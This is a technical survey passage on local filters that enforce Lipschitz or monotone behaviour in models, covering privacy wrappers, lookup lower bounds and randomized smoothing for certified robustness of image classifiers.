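For a single feature with n levels, Jha and Raskhodnikova arrange the levels in a balanced binary search tree. The middle level is the root, the middles of the two halves come below it, and so on. To answer a query at x, the filter follows the path from the root down to x. The root keeps its output. Each later level z keeps its output f(z) if that value satisfies the Lipschitz condition with the corrected output g(w) of every ancestor w. Otherwise, the filter sets g(z) to the largest value of g(w) − |z − w| over those ancestors.

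Any two levels x < y have a lowest common ancestor w in the tree, and w lies between them (it may be x or y itself). The filter makes both g(x) and g(y) compatible with g(w), so g(x) and g(y) differ by at most (w − x) + (y − w) = y − x. So g is Lipschitz everywhere.

In the four-point example from the first section, f has outputs 0, 3, 1 and 4 at inputs 0 to 3. With input 1 at the root, inputs 0 and 2 below it, and input 3 below input 2, the root keeps 3, and inputs 0 and 2 both get 3 − 1 = 2. At input 3, the output 4 conflicts with the new value 2 at input 2, so the filter assigns the larger of 3 − 2 and 2 − 1, which is 1. The result, 2, 3, 2, 1, is Lipschitz, but the highest output has become the lowest. Moving the 4 only as far as necessary, to 3, would also satisfy the proof. Jha and Raskhodnikova do not require g to be close to f, because in their setting a large error is only the penalty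 for a false claim.

In a balanced search tree over 100 levels, a path contains at most seven of them. With d features, the filter combines the levels from d paths in every possible way, so it needs at most 7^d lookups: 49 for two features, 16,807 for five and 282 million for ten. With n levels per feature, the bound is O((log n + 1)^d). The filter uses no randomness and its output is Lipschitz for every f, so the mechanism has pure differential privacy.

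For private data, d is the number of entries in x. If x has one yes/no entry for each of 50 patients, the bound is 2^50 runs of the program, or about 10^15, which equals the number of possible data sets. Awasthi and colleagues proved that exponential growth in d is unavoidable when outputs are unbounded. Lange and colleagues therefore assume that outputs lie between 0 and a known r.

### Moving violated pairs towards each other

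Lange and colleagues measure how badly a pair breaks the Lipschitz condition by its violation score,

|f(x) − f(y)| − d(x, y),

or zero if this is negative. Here d(x, y) is the number of steps between the inputs. A violation graph connects every pair whose score exceeds some threshold. From this graph, the filter selects a maximal matching, which is a set of pairs that share no inputs and to which no further pair can be added. It then moves the two outputs of each selected pair towards each other.

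If all scores are at most v at the start of a round, the filter uses a threshold of 2v/3 and moves each selected output by v/3. After the round, all scores are at most 2v/3. The first round starts with v = r, since no two outputs differ by more than r.

If two neighbouring inputs have outputs 0 and 4, and r = 4, their score is 4 − 1 = 3, which is above the first threshold of 8/3. The filter moves each output 4/3 toward the other, giving 4/3 and 8/3. This lowers the score to 1/3, so the filter doesn't move the pair again until round 7, when the threshold falls below 1/3. The filter needs 15 rounds to reach a Lipschitz constant of 1.01, and it moves this pair in five of them.

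| Round | Threshold | Move | Lower output | Higher output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.667 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 2.667 |
| 7 | 0.234 | 0.117 | 1.450 | 2.550 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.035 | 1.485 | 2.515 |
| 13 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 1.495 | 2.505 |
| 15 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 1.500 | 2.500 |

Moving the two values in one pair closer together can push other pairs apart, so it isn't obvious that every score falls. The proof uses the fact that if f(x) < f(y) < f(z) and the pairs (x, y) and (y, z) are both violated, the score of (x, z) is at least the sum of the other two scores. Two scores above 2v/3 would add up to more than 4v/3, which is impossible when no score exceeds v. No input can therefore be the higher member of one connected pair and the lower member of another, so every input moves in only one direction during a round.

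If a pair's score is above 2v/3, at least one of its inputs must be in the matching, because otherwise the filter could have added the pair. That input's output moves inwards by v/3 and the other output does not move outwards, so the score falls to at most 2v/3. If a pair has a lower score, its outputs may move outwards. If both do, the pair cannot have been violated before the round, because otherwise a chain of three violated pairs would have a total score above 4v/3. Each output moves by v/3, so the new score is at most 2v/3. If only one output moves outwards, the old score was at most v/3 by the same argument, so the new score is at most 2v/3.

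Each round cuts the bound on the scores by a third, so O(log r) rounds are enough for a fixed tolerance. Moving every output by a constant amount per round would take about r rounds.

The final function also stays close to f. Let h be the Lipschitz function nearest to f in average distance. If a move takes the lower output of a selected pair away from h, then h must be low at that input. Because h is Lipschitz, it must also be low enough at the other input that the higher output moves the full distance towards h. The total distance to h therefore never increases, so the final function is, on average, at most twice as far from f as h is, as with the swaps in the previous section.

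### Answering one query without running every round

The procedure described so far changes the whole function at once. To answer a single query at x, the filter needs only x's partner in each round, if it has one, and the outputs at x and that partner after the previous round. Like the swapping filter in the previous section, it finds each partner by examining only nearby inputs. It does this with a local matching algorithm by Mohsen Ghaffari. For a fixed seed, the partners the algorithm returns for all possible queries belong to the same matching.

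The number of lookups this search needs depends on the range r. Two outputs between 0 and r differ by at most r, so the inputs of a violated pair are fewer than r steps apart. On a grid with d features, each input has at most 2d neighbours and therefore at most (2d)^r possible partners. After the first round, checking whether a pair is violated requires outputs from the previous round, which in turn require outputs from the round before. Each round multiplies the number of lookups by d^O(r) · polylog n, where polylog n is a power of log n, so the total is (d^r · polylog n)^O(log r).

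Ghaffari's algorithm fails to produce a maximal matching for a small share of seeds, and g may then violate the Lipschitz condition. The privacy guarantee therefore has a δ above zero, unlike the binary-tree filter's, where δ is zero. The number of lookups depends on δ only through log(1/δ), so δ can be very small. In their privacy mechanism, Lange and colleagues stop the rounds early, when the Lipschitz constant is 2, and add noise of scale 2/ε to compensate.

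Staying close to f matters when an honest researcher submits a program f that is Lipschitz except for a bug affecting a few unusual data sets. Jha and Raskhodnikova's filter has no accuracy guarantee in this case. With the newer filter, the average error over all data sets is at most twice f's distance from the nearest Lipschitz function, plus O(1/ε) for the noise. If no input within about r · log r steps of the real data set x belongs to a violated pair, the filter returns f(x) exactly.

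### Discarding outputs and filling the gaps

Lange and colleagues' first filter limits the ℓ1 distance, and their second limits the ℓ0 distance, which is the number of changed outputs. The second filter needs only one round. It finds a maximal matching among all violated pairs, discards the outputs of every matched input, and keeps the rest. No two of the remaining inputs violate the condition, since the filter could otherwise have added them to the matching. At a discarded input x, the filter returns the largest value of f(y) − d(x, y) over the remaining inputs y, or 0 if that value is negative.

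Any repair must change at least one output in each matched pair, and this filter changes at most the two outputs in each pair, so it changes at most twice the minimum number. Its result is exactly 1-Lipschitz, compared with 1.01-Lipschitz for the ℓ1 filter. It also needs fewer lookups, d^O(r) · polylog n, because it has no earlier rounds to reconstruct.

The three filters give very different results for the four-point example.

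| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model f | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | |
| Binary-tree filter | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| ℓ1 filter (approximately) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ℓ0 filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The ℓ0 filter returns 0 everywhere because every maximal matching here includes all four inputs, which leaves no outputs to extend from. It still meets its guarantee, since it changes three outputs and the minimum is two. The ℓ1 filter changes all four outputs but makes the smallest possible total change. For a score, the ℓ1 filter is better unless only a few isolated outputs are wrong.

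### What the range means for a model's score

The same filters apply to a model whose score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the score may change by at most c when one feature moves by one level. Dividing the score by c turns this limit into a Lipschitz constant of 1 and stretches the range to r = 1/c. A limit of 0.25 per level gives r = 4, and a limit of 0.01 gives r = 100. The following table counts the inputs that could form a violated pair with a given input far from the edges of the grid.

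| Features d | c = 0.25 (r = 4) | c = 0.01 (r = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 198 |
| 3 | 62 | 1.3 million |
| 10 | 1,560 | 2.7 × 10^16 |

These are only the possible partners of one input. To find which pairs are in the matching, the filter may also have to examine those partners' possible partners, and the ℓ1 filter repeats this over several rounds. With many features, the filters are practical only for coarse limits such as 0.25 per level, which let the score go from 0 to 1 in four steps.

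The designer can make the limit coarser by merging levels. If 100 income levels become four bands, a limit of 0.01 per level corresponds to about 0.25 per band. The filter then has far fewer pairs to check, but the outputs for two applicants on either side of a band's edge may differ by 0.25 even if their incomes are almost equal.

For small r, the exact Lipschitz repair from the first section is a strong alternative. With ten features and c = 0.25, it needs at most 1,561 lookups, including the one at x, because it can skip inputs four or more steps away. It uses no seed, enforces the limit exactly, and leaves f unchanged if f already satisfies the limit. A curator who cares only about privacy and honest researchers could use it to get pure privacy.

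The matching filters limit the spread of errors better than the exact repair does. Suppose a model with ten features returns 1 everywhere except for a single faulty 0. The exact repair keeps the 0 and lowers the scores of all 1,560 other inputs within three steps of it to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The ℓ0 filter matches the faulty input with one other input and gives both 0.75. A mirror-image version of the exact repair, which raises scores instead of lowering them, would fix this fault by changing only one output, but it would spread a single faulty 1 among zeros just as widely.

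### Programs with unbounded outputs

Many statistics have a large range. A count over a million patients can be anything from 0 to a million, so r would be a million. For programs that compute such statistics, Lange and colleagues search for the answer with a filter that works on only a narrow window of outputs at a time.

The search starts with a guess t in the middle of the possible range. The curator clips the outputs of f to a window around t, which preserves the Lipschitz property if f has it. The ℓ0 filter then needs to handle only a range as wide as the window. If the filtered answer plus noise falls near the centre of the window, the curator releases it. Otherwise, the noisy answer indicates whether the true value is higher or lower, and the curator moves t in that direction, halving the step each time.

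With a million possible values, the search takes up to 20 steps. Privacy losses add up, so each step is limited to a loss of ε/20, and its noise has scale 20/ε instead of 1/ε. If f is Lipschitz, the released answer follows this noise distribution around f(x) with probability at least 99%.

The window must be wide enough that noise almost never sends the search in the wrong direction. In this example, its width is about 660/ε. Even with ε = 1, the ℓ0 filter would need r = 660, far larger than any r in the table above. The general bound on the number of lookups is d^O((κ log κ)/ε) · polylog(n/δ), where κ is the logarithm of the range. This is much smaller than 2^d for very large d, but the result is theoretical.

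Lange and colleagues compare it with two alternatives. One is Dwork and Lei's propose-test-release method, which estimates, with noise, how many records would have to change before the claimed Lipschitz constant fails, and releases an answer only if that number is large. After a small modification, it needs d^O(log(1/δ)/ε) lookups. For δ = 10^(−6), log₂(1/δ) is about 20, while κ log₂ κ is about 86 for a range of a million. If the hidden constants were equal, propose-test-release would need fewer lookups at ordinary values of δ, and the binary search would need fewer when δ must be extremely small or when the researcher can supply a much smaller range.

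The other alternative is TAHOE, by Kohli and Laskowski, which runs the program only on the real data set and versions of it with some records removed. It searches for a large subset of the records on which the program behaves as claimed, and refuses to answer if there is none. Linder, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified version in *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* and find that its noise exceeds the Laplace mechanism's by a factor proportional to log(1/δ)/ε. With ε = 1, δ = 10^(−6) and c = 1, their version's noise has scale 2,400, compared with 1 for the Laplace mechanism.

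### Running the program only on subsets of the records

TAHOE's restriction to subsets solves two problems with the earlier filters. A filter that also considers added records must account for every possible record, and there may be infinitely many. The claimed constant must also hold when someone adds an extreme record, which rules out common statistics such as the mean. For example, adding one high enough salary can move an average by any amount. But if 1,000 salaries lie within a band of width 50,000, removing any ten moves their average by at most 50,000 × 10/990, or about 505.

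Linder and colleagues call any mechanism that guarantees privacy for every program a privacy wrapper. Their Subset-Extension wrapper needs the program to be c-Lipschitz only on the real data set and its large subsets, and it adds noise proportional to c/ε, as the Laplace mechanism does. Its main step replaces f with

(f(x)/c + |x|)/2,

where |x| is the number of records. If f is c-Lipschitz, adding a record changes f(x)/c by between −1 and 1 and increases |x| by 1, so the new function rises by between 0 and 1. It is both monotone and 1-Lipschitz. TAHOE chooses arbitrarily among the largest well-behaved subsets, so neighbouring data sets can lead to quite different choices. Subset-Extension chooses the subset with the highest value of the new function and averages over several minimum sizes, which makes the choice stable enough for much less noise.

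A second wrapper, Sens-o-Matic, does without a claimed Lipschitz constant. The researcher supplies only the program and a finite list of possible outputs, and the curator can enforce the list by replacing any other output. The wrapper first makes the program monotone by taking

g(x) = max of f(z) over all subsets z of x with at least ℓ records.

This is the monotone envelope from the first section, with subsets instead of smaller inputs and a floor ℓ that the wrapper sets from a noisy count of the records.

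Monotonicity helps because it limits how much one record can change the number of records that must be removed to bring g down to a given value v. Adding a record to the data set raises this count by at most 1, since removing that record again takes one extra step. The count cannot fall, because deleting the added record from any subset never raises a monotone function. The count is therefore 1-Lipschitz for every v, however erratic the original program was. The wrapper uses this property to return, with high probability, a value between the lowest and highest outputs of f on the large subsets of x. A researcher whose program is stable under removals gets an accurate answer without having to prove anything about the program.

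These wrappers still run the program about |x|^λ times if they may remove up to λ records, and λ grows in proportion to 1/ε. With 1,000 records and λ = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to remove exactly ten records. Linder and colleagues prove that, in general, no privacy wrapper with similar accuracy can use far fewer runs.

The same techniques give a deterministic Lipschitz filter for outputs between 0 and r, which returns f(x) if f is c-Lipschitz on the subsets of x that lack at most r/c records. It makes |x|^O(r/c) lookups, regardless of how many kinds of record could exist. However, the corrected function is only guaranteed to be 14c-Lipschitz. For a score between 0 and 1, this bound restricts the function only if c is below 1/14, and the filter must then check subsets with 14 or more records removed.

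## Why exact filters can need exponentially many lookups

The local filters of the previous two sections become expensive as the number of constrained features grows. Awasthi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this in general. Their theorem concerns models with d yes/no features, whose domain {0,1}^d has 2^d inputs. For every seed, the filter must compute a function with the required property. If the model already has the property, the filter's answer at each input must also be within a tolerance a of the model's output with probability at least 2/3. For large enough d, every such filter makes at least 2^(0.009d) lookups on some model and some query, with probability at least 0.15.

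For the Lipschitz property, the theorem holds for any error a up to d/402. For monotonicity, it holds for any a, as long as the model's outputs can range from 0 to 2a + 1. It holds even if the filter can choose each lookup after reading the earlier outputs and can change a model that lacks the property by any amount. An earlier lower bound by Saks and Seshadhri applied only to distance-respecting filters, and another by Arnab Bhattacharyya and colleagues was strong only for filters that fix all their lookups in advance.

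### Two valid models and an invalid mixture

Suppose a model uses six yes/no features, each of which should only help an applicant. Applicant x has the first two features and applicant y has the first four. Model A returns 1 for everyone with at least two features and 0 for everyone else. Model B does the same, except that it also returns 0 for anyone with neither of the last two features. Both models are monotone. They differ only on the 11 inputs with at least two of the first four features and neither of the last two.

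A filter that leaves monotone models unchanged must return 1 for x on model A and 0 for y on model B. Suppose that none of the 11 inputs is looked up in both runs, counting x and y as lookups. We can then build a model C that copies A at the inputs the filter looked up for x and B at the rest of the 11.

| | x and the lookups for x, among the 11 | y and the rest of the 11 | All other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
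| Model A | 1 | 1 | same in all three |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | same in all three |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | same in all three |

On query x, every lookup to model C returns the same output as on model A, so the filter makes the same lookups and returns 1. On query y, every lookup returns the same output as on model B, so the filter returns 0. The filter's answers on model C are therefore not monotone, because y has every feature that x has. To avoid this, the two sets of lookups must share at least one of the 11 inputs. The filter could, for example, look up x whenever it answers query y.

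The Lipschitz proof has the same structure. Model A now returns the larger of 2 and the number of features an applicant has, and model B adds 1 on the same 11 inputs. On the mixture, the filter returns 2 for x and 5 for y, although x and y are only two steps apart. If each answer may be off by up to a, the two answers could be closer by 2a, so in the general proof model B adds some c greater than 2a instead of 1.

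### Counting the shared lookups

The filter can easily share a lookup between x and y for one pair, but it must do so for every pair. In the general proof, x has d/3 features and y has 2d/3, including all of x's. Model A is the same for every pair, so the filter makes a single set of lookups for x, which must overlap with its lookups for every such y.

With 60 features, each input x that has 20 of them lies below about 138 billion inputs y that have 40. Suppose the shared input z always has 30 features and lies between x and y. Each z lies below only about 30 million of those y, so the filter needs at least 4,588 lookups for x. If z is closer to x, each lookup for x covers more y, but the filter needs more lookups for each y because fewer x lie below z. In the extreme case, z is x itself, and the filter has to look up all 138 billion inputs x below each y.

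To show that no compromise avoids exponential growth, Awasthi and colleagues draw an arrow from each query to itself and to every input that the filter looks up for it. Each query therefore has one more outgoing arrow than it has lookups. The graph is a c-connector if, for every pair x and y, both have an arrow to some input z that has fewer than c features that y lacks and more than d/3 − c features in total. For c = 1, the inputs z that meet these two conditions are exactly those where models A and B differ. In any c-connector with c between d/201 and d/200, some input has at least 2^(0.01d) outgoing arrows. The limit on the error follows from this range, since c must exceed 2a and d/201 is twice d/402.

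Earlier proofs used different models for each pair x and y. An adaptive filter can make different lookups for the same x on each of those models, so the total over all models gives little information about the number on any one of them. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this problem by using one model A for all pairs and a model B that depends only on y. The proof needs one more step for randomized filters, which may handle different pairs correctly under different seeds. It uses about 41d seeds, chosen so that at least one works for each pair, and combines their lookups.

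### What the constants imply

At d = 1,000 the stated bound is 2^9, or 512 lookups, which is practical for a small model. At d = 10,000 it is 2^90, or about 10^27. The proof covers neither case, because it combines the lookups of 41d seeds and therefore requires 2^(0.01d) to exceed 41d · 2^(0.009d). This first happens near d = 20,000.

Awasthi and colleagues did not try to optimize these constants, so 512 is not an estimate of the number of lookups actually needed at 1,000 features. For filters that fix their lookups in advance, the bound by Bhattacharyya and colleagues is on the order of 2^(0.162d)/d lookups, or about 2^152 at d = 1,000 if the hidden constant is 1. Jha and Raskhodnikova showed that this bound also holds for the Lipschitz property, so it applies to their binary-tree filter, which makes at most 2^d lookups when the features are yes/no.

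If the user accepts a large error, a filter needs only two lookups. It can return (f(0) + f(1))/2 for every input, which is the average of the outputs for an applicant with no features and one with all of them. The result is constant, so it is both monotone and Lipschitz. If f is Lipschitz, f(x) differs from f(0) by at most the number of features x has, and from f(1) by at most the number it lacks. These numbers add up to d, so the error is at most d/2. This bound is 201 times the largest error the theorem covers, and how many lookups a filter needs for errors in between is an open question.

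Monotonicity has no such gap. If we rescale the outputs to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem applies to every permitted error below 0.5. A filter that always returns 0.5 needs no lookups and has an error of at most 0.5.

### Bounded outputs and filters that may fail

The Lipschitz proof uses models whose outputs range from d/3 to d, so it does not apply when outputs must lie between 0 and a small r. This is why the matching filters of the previous section can use far fewer lookups in that case. The lower bound for monotonicity still holds when the range is bounded, because the models in its proof return only two values.

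Lange and colleagues proved that their matching filters are nearly optimal in how the number of lookups depends on r. For even r ≥ 4 and d ≥ 65,536r, any filter that enforces a Lipschitz constant of 1 and leaves Lipschitz models unchanged needs (d/r)^Ω(r) lookups on some model, where Ω(r) means at least a constant times r. Awasthi and colleagues had left open whether a filter could use few lookups if its output were allowed to violate the property for a few seeds. Lange and colleagues answered this question by showing that the bound holds even if the filter fails for a quarter of all seeds.

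The proof relies on violated pairs being hard to find in a very large domain. It pairs each of 2^(d/64) random inputs, where the model returns 0, with a randomly chosen partner, where the model returns r. Lange and colleagues call these inputs and their partners anchor points. The output moves towards r/2 by 1 with each step away from an anchor point, and is r/2 everywhere else. If partners are r steps apart, the model is Lipschitz. If they are r − 1 steps apart, every pair violates the condition, and the filter has to change at least one output in each. With high probability, different pairs are too far apart to interfere with each other.

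For a query at an anchor point, the filter has to determine how far away the partner is, and only lookups less than r/2 steps from the partner help with this. For r = 4 and d = 1,000, there are 166 million possible partners at distance 3, and one lookup can rule out at most 998 of them, so ruling them all out takes at least 166,500 lookups. Choosing each lookup based on earlier results does not help, because until a lookup is that close to a partner, the filter could have predicted every output from the anchor points it already had.

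To cover filters that sometimes fail, the proof turns the filter into a test of whether the model is Lipschitz. The test runs the filter on six random anchor points and rejects the model if the filter changes any of the outputs. It wrongly rejects a Lipschitz model with probability at most 1/4. If the partners are too close, a working filter changes the output at no fewer than half of the anchor points, so it leaves all six unchanged with probability at most 1/64. Either way, the test is wrong less than a third of the time. Lange and colleagues show that any test this reliable needs (d/r)^Ω(r) lookups or an exponentially large sample, so the filter must make that many lookups too.

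The constants are again weak. The proof gives an exponent of at most r/32, so in the smallest case it covers, with r = 4 and 262,144 features, the lower bound is at most four lookups. The result also holds for filters that enforce only a Lipschitz constant of 1 + 1/(2r), but neither this proof nor the one by Awasthi and colleagues covers a constant of 2.

### Why preserving the average is also expensive

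Gergatsouli and colleagues show that a filter can need exponentially many lookups even when it only has to preserve the model's average output, and so may change a model that is already monotone. Their result applies to feasible filters, whose answer at x never exceeds the model's highest output at or below x. If the number of lookups such a filter makes grows more slowly than exponentially in d, there is a model whose average output is close to 1 before filtering and close to 0 after.

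The model is simple and already monotone. It returns 1 for every input with at least 40% of the features, which includes nearly all inputs when d is large. But with only a few lookups, a filter cannot distinguish this model from others that a feasible filter must treat very differently.

These other models use a random set S of about half the features, and a larger set T that contains S and about half of the remaining features. The second model returns 0 when an input's features all belong to T and more than d/10 of them lie outside S. Otherwise, it agrees with the first model. The third model is the same as the second, except that it returns 0 whenever an input's features all belong to T, regardless of how many lie outside S.

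Suppose the query is the input with exactly the features in T. On the third model, every output at or below this input is 0, so a feasible filter must return 0. The second model differs from the third only on inputs that lie mostly within S. The filter has no information about S when the query is T, so it almost never looks up one of these inputs and returns 0 on the second model too. Since S is a subset of T, the filter must also return 0 for S on the second model, by monotonicity.

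The last step compares the two models on the query S. A lookup can distinguish them only if it contains more than d/10 features from outside S that all belong to T. Each of these features has a 50% chance of belonging to T, so this almost never happens, and the filter also returns 0 for S on the first model. Because S is a random input, the filter returns 0 for nearly every input, although the first model returns 1.

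With q lookups and d features, the filter's average is at most q · 2^(−d/450), plus a much smaller term. For 1,000 lookups and 9,000 features, this is about 0.001. With the same number of lookups and 4,000 features, the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

### The accuracy lost by correcting a classifier afterwards

Correcting a model after training can also reduce its accuracy, however many lookups the filter makes. In 2022 Lange and colleagues used their swapping filter to learn monotone yes/no classifiers from labelled examples, first training a classifier without requiring monotonicity and then correcting it. If the best monotone classifier gets a share opt of the labels wrong, the trained classifier gets at most opt + ε wrong, but the corrected one may get up to 3 · opt + ε wrong.

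Suppose the trained classifier approves the weaker applicant and rejects the stronger one in 200 separate pairs, and is right about everyone else. In 100 of these pairs the labels match the classifier's outputs, so any monotone classifier makes at least one error in each. In the other 100 pairs both applicants have the same label, approval in 50 pairs and rejection in 50, so the classifier gets one applicant in each pair wrong. The filter has access only to the classifier's outputs, which are the same in all 200 pairs.

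| | Errors where the labels are out of order | Errors where the labels agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Best monotone classifier | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Same random answer for both applicants | 100 | 100 on average | 200 |
| Swapped answers | 200 | 100 | 300 |

Without the labels, no correction can average fewer than 200 errors here, twice the optimum. Lange and Vasilyan call this limit the black-box correction barrier. Even a perfect corrector cannot guarantee an error below 2 · opt + ε.

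Their method avoids the barrier by changing the training step. It searches for a real-valued polynomial that fits the labels almost as well as the best monotone classifier and is also within ε of some monotone function. It then corrects the polynomial, which changes the outputs by only O(ε) on average because the polynomial is already close to monotone. It rounds the result to yes or no at a single threshold, which preserves monotonicity. The total error is at most opt + O(ε).

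Training uses real-valued functions because averaging two monotone functions gives another monotone function, while averaging yes/no classifiers usually produces values between yes and no. The candidate polynomials therefore form a convex set, which standard optimization methods can search. If a candidate is too far from monotone, the algorithm finds a matching of its violated pairs and uses this matching to steer the search towards polynomials with lower outputs at the weaker inputs and higher outputs at the stronger ones.

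This solution requires control over training. A bank using a vendor's frozen model may still need exponentially many lookups unless it has its own data on outcomes, which it could use to identify which applicant the model got wrong in a pair that violates the constraint.

### Assumptions behind the lower bounds

The swapping method also shows how much the lower bounds depend on exactness. For a fixed ε, it takes time of about 2^√d, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is less than exponential in d, because it runs the filter only on inputs with close to d/2 features present. With ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, these are the inputs with between about 4,837 and 5,163 features present, which make up at least 99% of all inputs. Inputs with fewer features get the lowest output, and inputs with more get the highest.

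The result is still monotone everywhere, but it can be wrong at up to 1% of inputs even if the model was already monotone. Awasthi and colleagues' theorem does not allow this, since it requires a small error at every input. The theorem's hard pairs have 3,333 and 6,667 features and lie far outside the band. But 2^√d is 2^100 at 10,000 features, so the saving is more theoretical than practical.

The bounds are also worst-case results about specially constructed models, and a real credit model is unlikely to contain randomly placed anchor points. A filter could need far fewer lookups if it relied on an assumption about the model, but then it would have to enforce that assumption. A limit on the range is easy to enforce, because the filter can clip each output without further lookups. Lange and colleagues point out that an assumption such as "the model is already 10-Lipschitz" is much harder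 to enforce. If the assumption is false, a filter that relies on it may lose its guarantee.

Only the constrained features count towards d, so for many applications their number matters most. With ten constrained yes/no features, the exact monotone envelope needs at most 1,024 lookups per applicant, few enough that the exponential bounds have no practical effect.

All the proofs assume that the filter learns about the model only through lookups. Model C is hard for the filter because the filter cannot distinguish it from A on one query or from B on the other. A filter with access to the weights could distinguish all three without looking up any shared input, so it would be limited by computation instead of lookups.

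## Randomized smoothing of pretrained image classifiers

The exponential lower bounds for Lipschitz filters apply only to filters that leave a good model unchanged or nearly unchanged. Randomized smoothing drops that requirement and replaces the base model's output at x with its average output over random perturbations of x. This averaging limits the slope of any model with bounded outputs, and the number of lookups need not grow exponentially with the number of features.

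Most research on smoothing concerns image classifiers. An attacker can often make such a model misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Smoothing gives a proof that no change below a certain size can do this.

### How averaging limits the slope

Let z be a list of d independent standard normal numbers, one for each feature. The smoothed model with noise level σ is

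g(x) = E f(x + σz),

where E denotes the average over z. Suppose the outputs of f lie between 0 and 1. If x moves a short distance in some direction, the noisy inputs ahead of it become a little more likely and those behind it a little less likely. Differentiating the normal density shows that the slope of g in that direction is

E[f(x + σz) · t] / σ,

where t is the component of z in the same direction, and is itself a standard normal number. The average is largest if f is 1 wherever t is positive and 0 wherever t is negative. It then equals 1/√(2π), so the slope of g is at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. A limit on the slope in every direction is also a Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance, by a standard lemma that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, include in their survey. No smaller constant is possible, because a model that jumps from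 0 to 1 across a plane reaches this slope at the plane.

Salman, Li and colleagues (2019) proved a looser bound of √(2/π)/σ, about 0.8/σ, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Their proof replaces f · t with the absolute value of t, which counts both halves of the bell curve. Since f is never negative, only the positive half can add to the slope, so the constant can be halved to give a bound of about 0.4/σ.

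If the bank wants the score to change by at most 0.01 per income level, it needs σ = 40 levels. It can add the noise to income alone, since the limit concerns only income.

### How far an attacker can move an image

A classifier returns a class instead of a score. Its smoothed version returns the class that f gives most often to noisy copies of x. Let p be the probability of that class, and suppose that σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99. By the slope bound, p cannot fall to 1/2 until x has moved at least 0.49/0.8, or about 0.61. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, nearly doubled this distance. They proved that the class stays the same within the radius

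R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The proof uses the worst-case classifier for a given shift of x, which returns the class with probability p around the old position but as rarely as possible around the new one. This classifier therefore returns the class at the points that lose the most probability when x moves, which are those farthest back along the direction of the shift. These points form a half-space bounded by a plane σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. After a shift of length r, the half-space has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 while r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

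This radius is larger because g can be as steep as 0.4/σ only where p is close to 1/2. With σ = 0.5, the slope is at most 0.053 at p = 0.99, compared with 0.8 at p = 1/2. The classifier could be the half-space, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. If the probability p₂ of the second most likely class is also known, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))/2, which equals the simpler formula when there are only two classes.

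These distances assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate that, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

### The average and its estimate

The exact average is Lipschitz, but nobody can compute it for a large neural network. A deployed filter instead returns the mean of n model evaluations on noisy inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error of this mean is at most √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − α. With 10,000 evaluations and 99.9% confidence, this bound is about 0.02. Reducing it to 0.001 would take 3.8 million evaluations.

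The Lipschitz bound on the exact average does not carry over to the estimate. With σ = 0.5, the exact averages at two inputs 0.01 apart differ by at most 0.008. Each estimate can be off by almost 0.02, so the two estimates can differ by 0.047, nearly six times the bound. The filter can even return different answers when the same query is repeated.

Drawing the 10,000 perturbations once, from a fixed seed, makes the filter local, so the same applicant always gets the same score. But the estimate still has no Lipschitz bound. If f jumps from 0 to 1 at some income, the estimate rises from 0 to 1 in 10,000 jumps of 0.0001 each. Two incomes on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close, so no constant multiple of the distance between them can bound the change in the estimate. The error bound of 0.02 also assumes that the input does not depend on the seed. Someone who knows both the model and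 the seed could search for an input where the estimate is much further off.

On a finite domain, a fixed seed can give a stronger guarantee. Ten features with 100 levels each give 10^20 inputs. Dividing α by 10^20 in Hoeffding's formula gives an error bound that holds for all of them at once. With 10,000 lookups, this raises the bound only from 0.02 to 0.052. For 99.9% of seeds, the outputs at any two neighbouring inputs then differ by at most 0.4/σ + 0.104. Reducing the 0.104 term to 0.01 takes about 1.1 million lookups.

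Cohen and colleagues use separate procedures for certifying and predicting. To certify an image, the filter picks a likely class from 100 noisy copies, then uses many more to compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies get that class, the lower bound is about 0.987, which gives a radius of 1.11 instead of the 1.16 that p = 0.99 would give. Even if all 10,000 get that class, the lower bound is only 0.9993, so the filter cannot certify a radius above 3.2σ with that many copies.

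Prediction needs fewer lookups than certification, because the filter only checks that the leading class is clearly ahead and abstains if it is not. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the filter abstained on 12% of images with 100 lookups, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 lookups took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate from 100,000 took 110 seconds.

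The certificate applies to the exact smoothed classifier, but users query an approximation that estimates its output from a finite number of noisy samples. An attacker can move an image within the certified radius to a point where p, the probability that the base classifier returns the right class under noise, is barely above 1/2. The exact classifier still returns the right class there, but the deployed classifier usually abstains because its samples are too few to establish that p exceeds 1/2.

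### An exact bound for ℓ1 distance

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes a smoothing method that has no sampling error. The method divides each feature's range into blocks of width w, shifts the block boundaries by a random amount, and evaluates the model at the centre of the block that contains x. The smoothed output is the exact average over all shifts.

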